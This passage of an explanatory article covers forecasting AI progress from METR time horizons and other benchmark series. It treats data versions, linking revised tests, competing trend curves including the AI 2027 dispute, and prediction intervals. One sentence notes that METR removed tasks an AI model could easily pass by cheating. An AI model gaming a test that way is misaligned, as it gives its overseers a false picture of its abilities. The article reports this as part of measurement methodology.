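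METR introduced its method in March 2025 and applied it to AI models going back to 2019. Plotting the results by test date would compress six years of progress into a few months, so the horizontal axis should show release dates. The forecaster also needs to know when each result became public. According to its log, METR added GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to the series on 4 February 2026. A backtest with a forecast origin of 31 January 2026 has to leave it out, even though the model had already been released.

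METR publishes a time horizon only once an AI model is public, so its series omits unreleased models that companies are using internally. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation inside Anthropic covered three unreleased AI models whose training had ended between July and October.

Anthropic had earlier estimated, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5, that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the curve than for this estimate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that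 the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are added.

Outsiders can't simply add these points to a public series. They come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It shares few scores with Epoch AI's version, so the two aren't directly comparable, according to the summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Unreleased AI models also have no release date. If a forecaster dates them by the end of training and the other models by release, the newest points move left and the line gets steeper.

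### What a correction does to a series

Tests change over time, as AI models do. In FrontierMath, for example, 43% of the problems in the easier tiers were flawed. An AI model that could solve half of the sound problems would have scored about 28% on the first version, assuming that no model got credit for a flawed problem, and would score 50% on a corrected version. A forecaster who plotted old scores followed by new ones would see a gain of more than 20 points that came only from correcting the test.

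For the ECI, Epoch AI divides the old scores by 0.57. This removes the jump, provided the flawed problems were as hard as the rest. If an AI model has taken both versions, Epoch AI uses only its score on the corrected one.

Other revisions change old values without anyone running a new test. METR's March 2026 correction lowered time horizons that forecasters had already used, and Epoch AI may revise the two fixed values that set the ECI's scale, which would shift every other score. Forecasters therefore have to state their data vintage, meaning the version of the series they used on a given date. Without a saved copy of that version, nobody can later tell a bad forecast from a revised measurement. Surveys have the same problem, as when the US Census Bureau changed its question about firms' use of AI.

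### Linking two versions

When a test changes too much for a simple rescaling, the forecaster needs some AI models that took both versions. A linking regression plots their new scores against their old ones and fits a straight line:

*g*(new) = *α* + *β* × *g*(old) + error.

Here *g* is the scale on which the forecaster compares the scores, which for time horizons is the base-2 logarithm. If the slope *β* equals 1, the new version multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, 2^*α*. This shifts the level of the trend line but leaves the doubling time unchanged, so one conversion factor is enough to join the two series.

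With any other slope, the new version also changes the measured speed of progress. If *β* is 1.2, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a rise by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, on the new one. A trend that doubled every 180 days on the old version would double every 150 days on the new one, for the same AI models.

### METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR made a change of this kind in January 2026, when it added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and altered 53. It usually removed or altered a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI model could easily pass by cheating. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the largest estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed timed attempts on only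 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new version, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old one.

METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On the new tasks, three AI models each got nearly the same results with both programs. METR attributed most of the revision to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs.

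The revision lowered the later GPT-4's time horizon by 57%, but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7% and o3's by 29%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it is therefore now measuring a slightly different trend.

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Retesting them would have required substantial changes to the software that lets an AI model use tools. For the trend since 2019, METR built a hybrid series from the old values for these three models and new values for the rest. The hybrid series had the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days, but its points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

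This is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR joined the two versions without converting the old values. If METR had converted the whole old series using a slope of 1.2, the doubling time would have been about 163 days. That conversion would also have been a guess, because no AI model weaker than GPT-4 took both versions, and a link between versions may not hold outside the range of AI models used to estimate it.

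Readers can easily mistake a change of test for a change in AI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treated the release as news that METR's "estimates of AI progress have gotten a lot faster", and compared the new figures with the old doubling time of seven months. But most of the difference comes from starting the series in 2024 instead of 2019, which cut the doubling time from 196 days to 109 on the old version of the test. The new version lowered it only a little further, to 89 days. Joining the next version to the series will be harder, because the November 2026 task suite adds more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports.

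### How many common AI models a link needs

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a regression linking METR's two versions, using the seven AI models with values on both, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Dividing the old version's doubling time since 2023 of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR reported for the new version. The same regression on METR's January table gives a slope of about 1.26. The difference is probably because Costa used values downloaded in August, after the March correction had lowered recent time horizons.

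Seven AI models are very few, and they are unevenly spread. Two are versions of GPT-4 with time horizons under 10 minutes, and the other five all lie between about one and five hours, so the slope depends heavily on the GPT-4 pair. Leaving out one AI model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa calculated that a link this small has an 80% chance of detecting a slope different from 1 only if it differs by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference with the same reliability would take about 31 common AI models, assuming the same noise and the same spread of scores. Choosing AI models evenly across the old range could reduce that number. The regression also treats the old values as exact, and errors in them normally pull a slope towards zero, so the true slope could be higher.

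The slope relating two versions of a test can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages, 1.98 with their logarithms and 0.98 with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A forecaster could conclude from the same twelve scores that the new test preserves the gaps between AI models or that it doubles them. Log-odds suit percentages better because log-odds have no ceiling at 100%, but that alone doesn't make them the correct scale.

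Costa mainly examines whether public records support forecasts at all, in an audit of 62 AI models up to 12 August 2026. Some forecasters would like to plot ability against the computing power used in training instead of time, but only seven of the 62 models have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 have a time horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The gaps depend on what companies disclose, so forecasters can't treat them as random.

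The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon work. Those 52 results share tasks, human times and a method, so an error in any of these could affect all of them. But the audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the 62 AI models partly for a planned analysis of compute and ability. Costa states that the sample is not a census, and a selection with more of Epoch AI's benchmark scores would have given METR a smaller share. The shortage of AI models that took both versions depends less on that selection, since METR's own table of revised estimates has only seven such models.

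### A checklist before fitting a curve

- The forecaster has saved a copy of the data and can name the version of the test.
- The rule for choosing points was fixed before anyone fitted a curve, and another reasonable rule gives a similar slope.
- Each point has a confidence interval, and the slope survives the removal of the latest record.
- All dates on the axis mean the same thing, and a separate column records when each result became public.
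- Where the test changed, the forecaster has estimated a link from AI models spread across the old range, and reports its slope with an interval.
- The AI models had comparable tools, numbers of attempts and computing budgets during the test.
- At least one independent source shows a similar trend, or the forecast states that everything depends on one organisation's measurements.

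## Choosing and fitting a trend curve

After choosing the data points, a forecaster needs a formula that gives a value for any date. Analysts of METR's time horizons mostly use five formulas, which can all closely fit the same past measurements and still give very different forecasts.

### Five candidate curves

Let *h* be the time horizon and *t* the time since the start of the series. The simplest candidate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, log₂ *h* = *a* + *t*/*T*. It has two parameters, the starting level *a* and the constant doubling time *T*. The predicted horizon eventually exceeds any threshold but is finite at every date.

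A quadratic adds a squared term, log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*². The doubling time at time *t* is 1/(*b* + 2*ct*), so it keeps shrinking if *c* is positive, though *h* stays finite at every date. Every quadratic has a turning point, and if *c* is negative, the curve peaks there and then falls, which a frontier can't do.

A power law, log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt*^*c*, has an adjustable exponent, *c*. If *c* is 1, the curve is the straight line again. Growth is faster than exponential if *c* is above 1 and slower if *c* is below 1.

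A hyperbola, *h* = *A*/(*E* − *t*)^*q*, becomes infinite at the end date *E*, which forecasters call a singularity. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before *E* if *q* is 1, and a smaller share if *q* is larger.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, has a ceiling *L*:

*h* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Far below the ceiling *L*, *h* grows almost exponentially. At the date *m*, the inflection point, *h* reaches half of *L* and grows fastest in hours per month. Growth then slows, and *h* levels off just under *L*.

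Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and the first doubling takes four months on every curve. On the three curves that bend upwards, the next doubling takes 10% less time. The S-curve has a ceiling of 40 hours.

| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 7.3 hours | 26 hours | 38 hours |
| Straight line | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Power law | 9.7 hours | 121 hours | 1,700 hours |
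| Quadratic | 10.2 hours | 216 hours | 9,500 hours |
| Hyperbola | 10.4 hours | 415 hours | 3.8 million hours |

The one-year forecasts span a narrower range than METR's confidence interval for a typical AI model, but the highest three-year forecast is 100,000 times the lowest.

### Least squares and the scale of the errors

Most forecasters fit the curve by least squares. They measure the gap between the curve and each point, square the gaps, add them up, and choose the parameters that make the total as small as possible. For the straight line, with *y* = log₂ *h* and bars marking averages, this gives

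1/*T* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)².

Squaring the gaps makes one gap of 10 count as much as a hundred gaps of 1, so the fitted curve depends heavily on whether the forecaster measures the gaps in hours or in logarithms of hours.

The six frontier values from METR's January 2026 table given earlier, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, show how fitting in logarithms differs from fitting in minutes. Least squares on the logarithms gives a doubling time of 137 days. The fitted line predicts 7 minutes for the later GPT-4, almost twice its measured 3.6, and 178 minutes for GPT-5, 17% below its measured 214. The squared error for GPT-5 is over 100 times that for the later GPT-4 in minutes, but only about one-thirteenth of it in logarithms.

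Fitting an exponential curve to the same six values in minutes instead gives a doubling time of about 143 days. Removing both versions of GPT-4 shortens the logarithmic estimate from 137 days to 120 but leaves the exponential curve's estimate at about 143, because the early points had almost no influence on that fit.

Least squares works best when all the errors are of similar size. METR's errors are similar in size only on a logarithmic scale, because an error of a factor of 2 could mean a few minutes for GPT-4 and several hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Fitting the curve in minutes instead gives the most weight to the least certain measurements.

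Curves fitted on different scales also can't be compared fairly. When error is measured in minutes, the exponential fitted in logarithms has a total squared error about 60% higher than the exponential fitted in minutes. An analyst who fits a hyperbola or an S-curve in minutes and compares it with METR's logarithmic fit therefore gives the new curve an advantage that doesn't come from its shape.

### An S-curve that put the peak of growth in June 2025

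Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons rather than to their logarithms. They used the 15 record-setting AI models in METR's older series, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their sigmoid had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted their preprint. METR had also tried a sigmoid and put the inflection point far in the future.

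Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as in METR's data, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the data, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

The paper doesn't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but it can be estimated as twice the curve's value at the inflection point, which falls on 6 June. On METR's older task suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes as close to the data as its small error suggests, its value on 6 June was between about 1.5 and 2.3 hours, so its ceiling is between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

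The sigmoid's ceiling proved far too low within months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last AI model in the preprint's data, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task suite. That is slightly above the ceiling, but the confidence interval is too wide to show whether the model really passed it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, scored 12 hours on the newer suite. The newer suite had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives at most about 7 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

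Time horizons may still have a ceiling. An S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from data that are still far below it. In the example above, raising the ceiling from 40 hours to 400 changes the one-year forecast only from 7.3 hours to 7.9, so a forecaster could refit the curve after every release and get a higher ceiling each time.

### Progress as a series of waves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a curve with two parts, which needs a separate test:

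*h* = *γ*₁ × *B* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *R*).

*B* is the ability an AI model gets from basic training, and *R* is what it gains from training to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. The curve was fitted to the passes and failures on METR's tasks, so the objection to fitting in minutes doesn't apply. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic training and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

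This curve is based on the idea that separate technologies multiply each other's effects. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last inflection point. A trend that looks like one exponential could therefore consist of several waves, and it would end if no new wave came. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

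The two-part curve gives much the same forecast as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came too early to distinguish the two. In June 2026, *R* is at half of its final value and *B* is past half of its own, so the curve can grow less than fourfold from there. Extending GPT-5's old value at METR's original doubling time of seven months gives about 6 hours for that date, which puts a rough limit of 25 hours on the curve's final level. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is well above that limit if it means about 40 hours. But that figure comes from a different task suite and through two news outlets, so it is weaker evidence than the results that exceeded the single sigmoid's forecasts.

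Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The abstract of a later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats that aim, but the title now states outright that growth is not exponential: *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their results support the claim that such forecasts are fragile better than they support the title, since a curve that fitted the past more closely than METR's gave a much worse forecast.

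### Four shapes with almost the same fit

METR fits its trend line to time horizons it has already estimated. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss instead estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the abilities of the AI models and the trend together. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and uses the data to narrow that range. Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve for the trend in ability, measured on a logarithmic scale.

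Moss scored each curve by how well it predicted results held out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to show which curve was best. The held-out results came from the same period as the rest, so even a clearly better score would not have proved that a curve could predict later AI models. The forecasts in the table are for a 50% time horizon. Moss used 125 years as one possible threshold for an AI that could automate coding.

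| Curve | One month: average date (95% interval) | 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
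| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give average dates that differ by 10 months for the lower threshold and by two and a half years for the higher one. Each interval assumes its curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the curve is correct, because the method treats the human times as exact.

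METR's newer series, which starts with GPT-4, is some evidence against slower-than-exponential growth, because the power law fitted to it bent upwards. When Moss added the older AI models, the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, and the four scores were still within about 3 points of each other. A METR employee guessed in the comments that a straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend would fit best over the whole period.

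### Hyperbolas and their end dates

Moss also tried a curve with an end date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range Moss assumed at the start, so it came from that assumption and not from METR's measurements.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared a hyperbola with an exponential using Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 among the candidate curves according to how well they fit, after a penalty for each extra parameter. The exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45 for METR's 50% time horizons. The hyperbola got 0.99 for the length of the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers.

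There is a good mathematical reason for this measure to become infinite. People also fail more often on longer tasks. If the log-odds of success are *a* − *b* × log *t* for both people and AI, where *t* is the length of the task, the two lines cross where

log *t* = (*a*_AI − *a*_human) / (*b*_AI − *b*_human).

The AI models already did better than people on short tasks, but their success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer. The task length at which the two success curves cross has the difference between their slopes in its denominator, so it goes to infinity as the slopes become equal. The fitted hyperbola reached infinity on 2 September 2026. Assuming that people succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on their fitted curve, moved the date to 16 April 2027.

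An addendum reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already effectively matched the human slope. Reaching infinity on this measure is therefore a modest result, especially since METR considers its testers poorly motivated to finish long tasks, and their fitted curve puts their success rate at about 3% on month-long tasks. The 0.99 is also uncertain, because the analysis leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its author found that the weights change considerably with the choice of points.

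### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of superhuman AI that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with the best-known forecast with an end date. The forecast predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's 80% time horizons to a level the forecasters judged sufficient. They gave 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

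If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take

*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *d*).

With the forecast's central values of 4.5 months for *T* and 0.9 for *d*, time horizons become infinite after 45 months, even without accounting for AI speeding up research. The curve is a hyperbola with *q* of about 6.6.

A physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in a critique that the present time horizon doesn't appear in this formula. With *T* and *d* unchanged, an AI model that could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could handle 15-minute tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, replied that one shouldn't change the starting level alone. They think doublings get easier as AI becomes more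 capable, so a lower starting level should come with a longer doubling time, and the whole curve should shift later.

That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but the end date still depends entirely on two uncertain numbers, the doubling time and *d*. By December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their central values to between 5.5 and 6 months for the doubling time and 0.92 for *d*. With these values, the same formula gives 69 to 75 months instead of 45.

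titotal also ran the forecast backwards from its starting date. The superexponential curve fitted METR's past values poorly, and the forecast implied that AI had once slowed research down. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced both problems mainly to a programming mistake. The forecast assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the program gave 3.06, the geometric mean of those two factors. They had meant to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

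Correcting this mistake delayed the median date by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past well, but Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute that largely to luck, because they had not checked the fit before publishing. This and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

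They still defend the superexponential curve and now think it deserved more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible with finite computing power and better algorithms, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. They also argue that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

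The argument from infinity doesn't work for an AI that merely equals METR's human testers. METR's measure requires a fixed success rate, and the testers fall below 50% on long tasks, so such an AI would have a finite time horizon. An infinite time horizon is plausible for the system Lifland and Kokotajlo have in mind, which is far better than people and has more working time and computing power on longer tasks. But this doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months, well beyond any time horizon METR had measured by then.

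titotal's broader complaint was that the forecast had too many parameters for so few data points, and that many other curves fitted the past. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree about the other curves. They defend the extra parameters because they would otherwise have to adjust a simpler forecast by intuition. That is a fair reason to write the assumptions down, since titotal could find the mistake only because the code was public. It doesn't make the output a measurement, and after the dispute they added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

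### What can justify a choice when fit cannot

With about a dozen noisy points, a curve with few parameters is the safer default. A third parameter nearly always improves the fit to past data, often by following the noise. A small error in estimating how sharply the trend bends also produces a forecast error that grows with the square of the lead time on a quadratic, and faster on a hyperbola. For time horizons, the default is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who prefers another curve should show how much the forecast differs from that line.

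An S-curve is the natural choice for series with a known ceiling, such as test scores and the share of firms that use AI. Nobody knows the ceiling for time horizons, but the test can limit how long a horizon it can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the newer task suite "now nearly saturated". According to Faisal, the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months after METR added longer tasks in November 2026.

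A forecaster can use a known mechanism to justify a bend that the data don't yet show, if they can say when the bend should start and how strong it should be. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning can't keep increasing its share of computing budgets, and meets the timing part of that test by placing the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is evidence for an upward bend. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. But METR had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about such limits several times during the investigation. It also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so might overstate the real improvement.

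The choice of curve matters least when the lead time is short. In the example at the start of this section, all five curves agreed to within a factor of 1.5 after one year. Over a year, a forecaster can use the straight line without deciding whether the trend is hyperbolic or has a ceiling, and can test that choice on past data, as Epoch AI has done. For thresholds such as 125 years, the forecast depends mainly on the choice of curve, so the forecaster should publish the dates from several curves and explain how much weight each one gets.

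## Letting the trend drift, and putting a range around the forecast

A trend curve gives a single value for each future date, but the outcome will almost certainly differ from it for five reasons. The measurements are noisy, since METR's estimate for one AI model is often uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. True ability also scatters around the curve, because some releases bring larger gains than others. The slope is uncertain because it is estimated from a handful of points, and the shape is uncertain because several curves fit those points about equally well. The trend may also break after the forecast origin, the cutoff date for the forecaster's data.

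Most forecasting software allows for only some of this. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the usual ranges generally count the random scatter and treat everything else as known. The post reports earlier tests of 95% prediction intervals from exponential smoothing, a standard family of methods, on data held back from the fit. The intervals contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) also warns that intervals tend to be too narrow, because curves usually predict new data less accurately than their fit to the old data suggests.

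### Knowing the slope without knowing the next value

*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) explains that a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in an estimated parameter, such as a slope. A prediction interval should cover all the errors that affect a future observation. Forecasters of AI often publish a confidence interval for the doubling time, and readers can easily mistake that interval for the range of likely outcomes.

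In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The best AI model in their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Extending that value to November 2025 at the slowest and fastest rates in the interval gives 2.1 to 3.0 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task suite, so a forecaster who had predicted that range would have missed badly. The miss doesn't prove the doubling time wrong, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 began at 1 hour 49 minutes, and measurement error alone could explain the gap.

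AI models share much of the measurement error, so the slope of the trend can be more certain than any single point, but the shared error still makes the level of the forecast less certain. Fithian found a formula for a model's chance of success that predicts task results better than a logistic curve, and the estimated time horizons depend on which formula the analyst uses.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

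Suppose a company releases an AI model with twice the time horizon that the trend implied. The forecast depends on whether later models keep that extra doubling. A fixed trend assumes they don't:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *e*(*t*).

Here *y* is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, *b* is the growth per period and *e* is a random shock. The next value has a fresh shock of its own, so progress returns to the line. A random walk with drift assumes that later models keep the gain:

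*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *b* + *e*(*t*).

In a random walk with drift, each value starts from the previous one, and the drift *b* is the average step. This suits lasting changes better than a fixed trend does, such as a new training technique that competitors copy and later models build on. The fixed trend suits a lucky test score, because the luck doesn't carry over to the next AI model.

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out how uncertain each forecast is. For a fixed trend fitted to *n* evenly spaced observations, the variance of the forecast error at a lead time of *τ* periods is approximately

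*σ*² × (1 + 4/*n* + 12*τ*/*n*² + 12*τ*²/*n*³).

*σ* is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. The 1 represents the scatter of the future value, and 4/*n* represents uncertainty about the height of the line at the end of the data. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope, whose effect grows with every period. The term 12*τ*/*n*² is needed because the errors in height and slope are correlated, since a line that is too steep usually also ends too high.

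For a random walk whose drift comes from *m* past changes, the variance is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

*K* is the standard deviation of the shocks in one period. The *τ* term reflects the accumulation of shocks, so it remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from the error in the estimated drift. For a forecast 20 periods ahead, the expected squared error is 2.4*σ*² for a fixed trend fitted to 20 past observations and 40*K*² for a random walk with drift estimated from 20 past changes.

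If shocks last and the forecaster fits a fixed trend anyway, the reported uncertainty is far too small. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations that followed a random walk. When they fitted a fixed trend to each, the slope estimates varied 12 times as much across series as the standard formula implied. When they instead fitted a random walk to series that followed a fixed trend, the reported error of the growth rate was about 10 times too large.

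The two methods can still give the same growth rate. In a textbook example about visitors to Australia, *9.4 Stochastic and deterministic trends* estimates growth of 0.17 million visitors a year with both methods, but the prediction interval is much wider for the one that allows for lasting shocks.

### A worked example with six time horizons

A least-squares line through the six frontier values in METR's January 2026 table, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, has a doubling time of 137 days. The scatter around that line has a standard deviation of 0.66 doublings, or a factor of about 1.6.

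In a random walk, the drift estimate depends only on the first and last values. The time horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The shocks are the differences between each rise and the rise expected over the same number of days. Their estimated standard deviation over a year is 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6.

The formulas above assume evenly spaced points, so the table uses versions that work with the actual dates. Lead times start at Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, and the ranges are 80% prediction intervals. Because the noise is also estimated from these six points, the intervals use Student's *t* distribution, which makes them about 20% wider on the logarithmic scale than the normal distribution would.

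| Lead time | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 hours (5.4–31) | 12 hours (4.0–38) |
| 12 months | 33 hours (12–86) | 28 hours (5.1–160) |
| 36 months | 1,300 hours (320–5,400) | 810 hours (20–32,000) |

Six months ahead, the fixed-trend and random-walk intervals are similar. At 36 months, the fixed-trend interval extends a factor of 4 in each direction, and the random-walk interval a factor of 40. In the random walk, accumulated shocks add more variance than uncertainty about the drift does until the lead time exceeds 2.7 years, the length of the data.

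In May 2026, METR published a figure of at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview. That figure is compatible with both six-month intervals, so this single result at a short lead time doesn't help to choose between the two methods.

The random walk's intervals are probably too wide here, because it treats every shock as permanent, including measurement errors. Two of the five steps account for 90% of the estimated noise. One is the near-zero gain between the two versions of GPT-4. The other is the doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 in 51 days, though the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The random walk also allows values to fall, which a record cannot do. Its lower limits at six and 12 months are below the 5.3 hours that Opus 4.5 had already reached.

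The fixed trend errs the other way by assuming that no gain or delay carries over. The best range lies between the two, but six data points are too few to show where.

### How the error formula did on 53 technologies

Other technologies have longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk on the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels, chemicals and DNA sequencing. They started with 66 yearly series and kept the 53 in which costs had clearly fallen.

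They used hindcasting, also called backtesting. For each technology, they started from a past year, estimated the drift and noise from the five yearly changes up to then, and forecast every later year for which they had data. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

To combine technologies with different amounts of noise, they divided each error by the estimated noise of its own series. The expected square of the result is

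(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The second bracket is the same as before. The fraction in front allows for error in estimating the noise, and with *m* = 5 it doubles the expected squared error. At a lead time of 20 years, the formula's expected squared error falls from 200 with five past changes to about 52 with 16.

Actual errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large at every lead time. Typical errors were therefore about 1.4 times the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast improvement tended to come before another fast year, so shocks partly repeated themselves instead of cancelling. They added a parameter *θ*, the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year's change:

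*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *b* + *v*(*t*) + *θv*(*t* − 1).

With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones closely at almost every lead time, and the errors fitted the predicted *t* distribution. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it gave this match, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the value beforehand. Estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. Still, a single value could easily have failed to fit 20 lead times at once.

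The forecasts were also slightly biased at lead times above 11 years, where costs fell more slowly than predicted. The selection of technologies probably hides more of this bias. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies were improving, including years that should have been withheld from the hindcasts. A forecaster in the past could not have known to exclude nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost rose later.

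They also found that technologies that improved faster were noisier. For the fast ones, the yearly noise was typically about 80% of the yearly improvement. In the six time horizons above, the noise is 57% of the drift, so the random walk's very wide three-year interval is not unusual for a technology improving as fast as AI.

The value 0.63 shouldn't be applied directly to forecasts of time horizons. Averaging costs over a year carries shocks forward, but noise in test scores has the opposite effect, since a lucky record tends to be followed by a smaller measured gain. Farmer and Lafond had one observation for every year, and they studied costs rather than abilities.

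### What standard methods can do with 15 to 30 points

A local linear trend model includes both fading and lasting shocks. It has a hidden level and a slope that both drift, plus measurement noise. It reduces to a fixed trend if neither the level nor the slope receives shocks, and to a random walk with drift if only the level receives shocks and there is no measurement noise.

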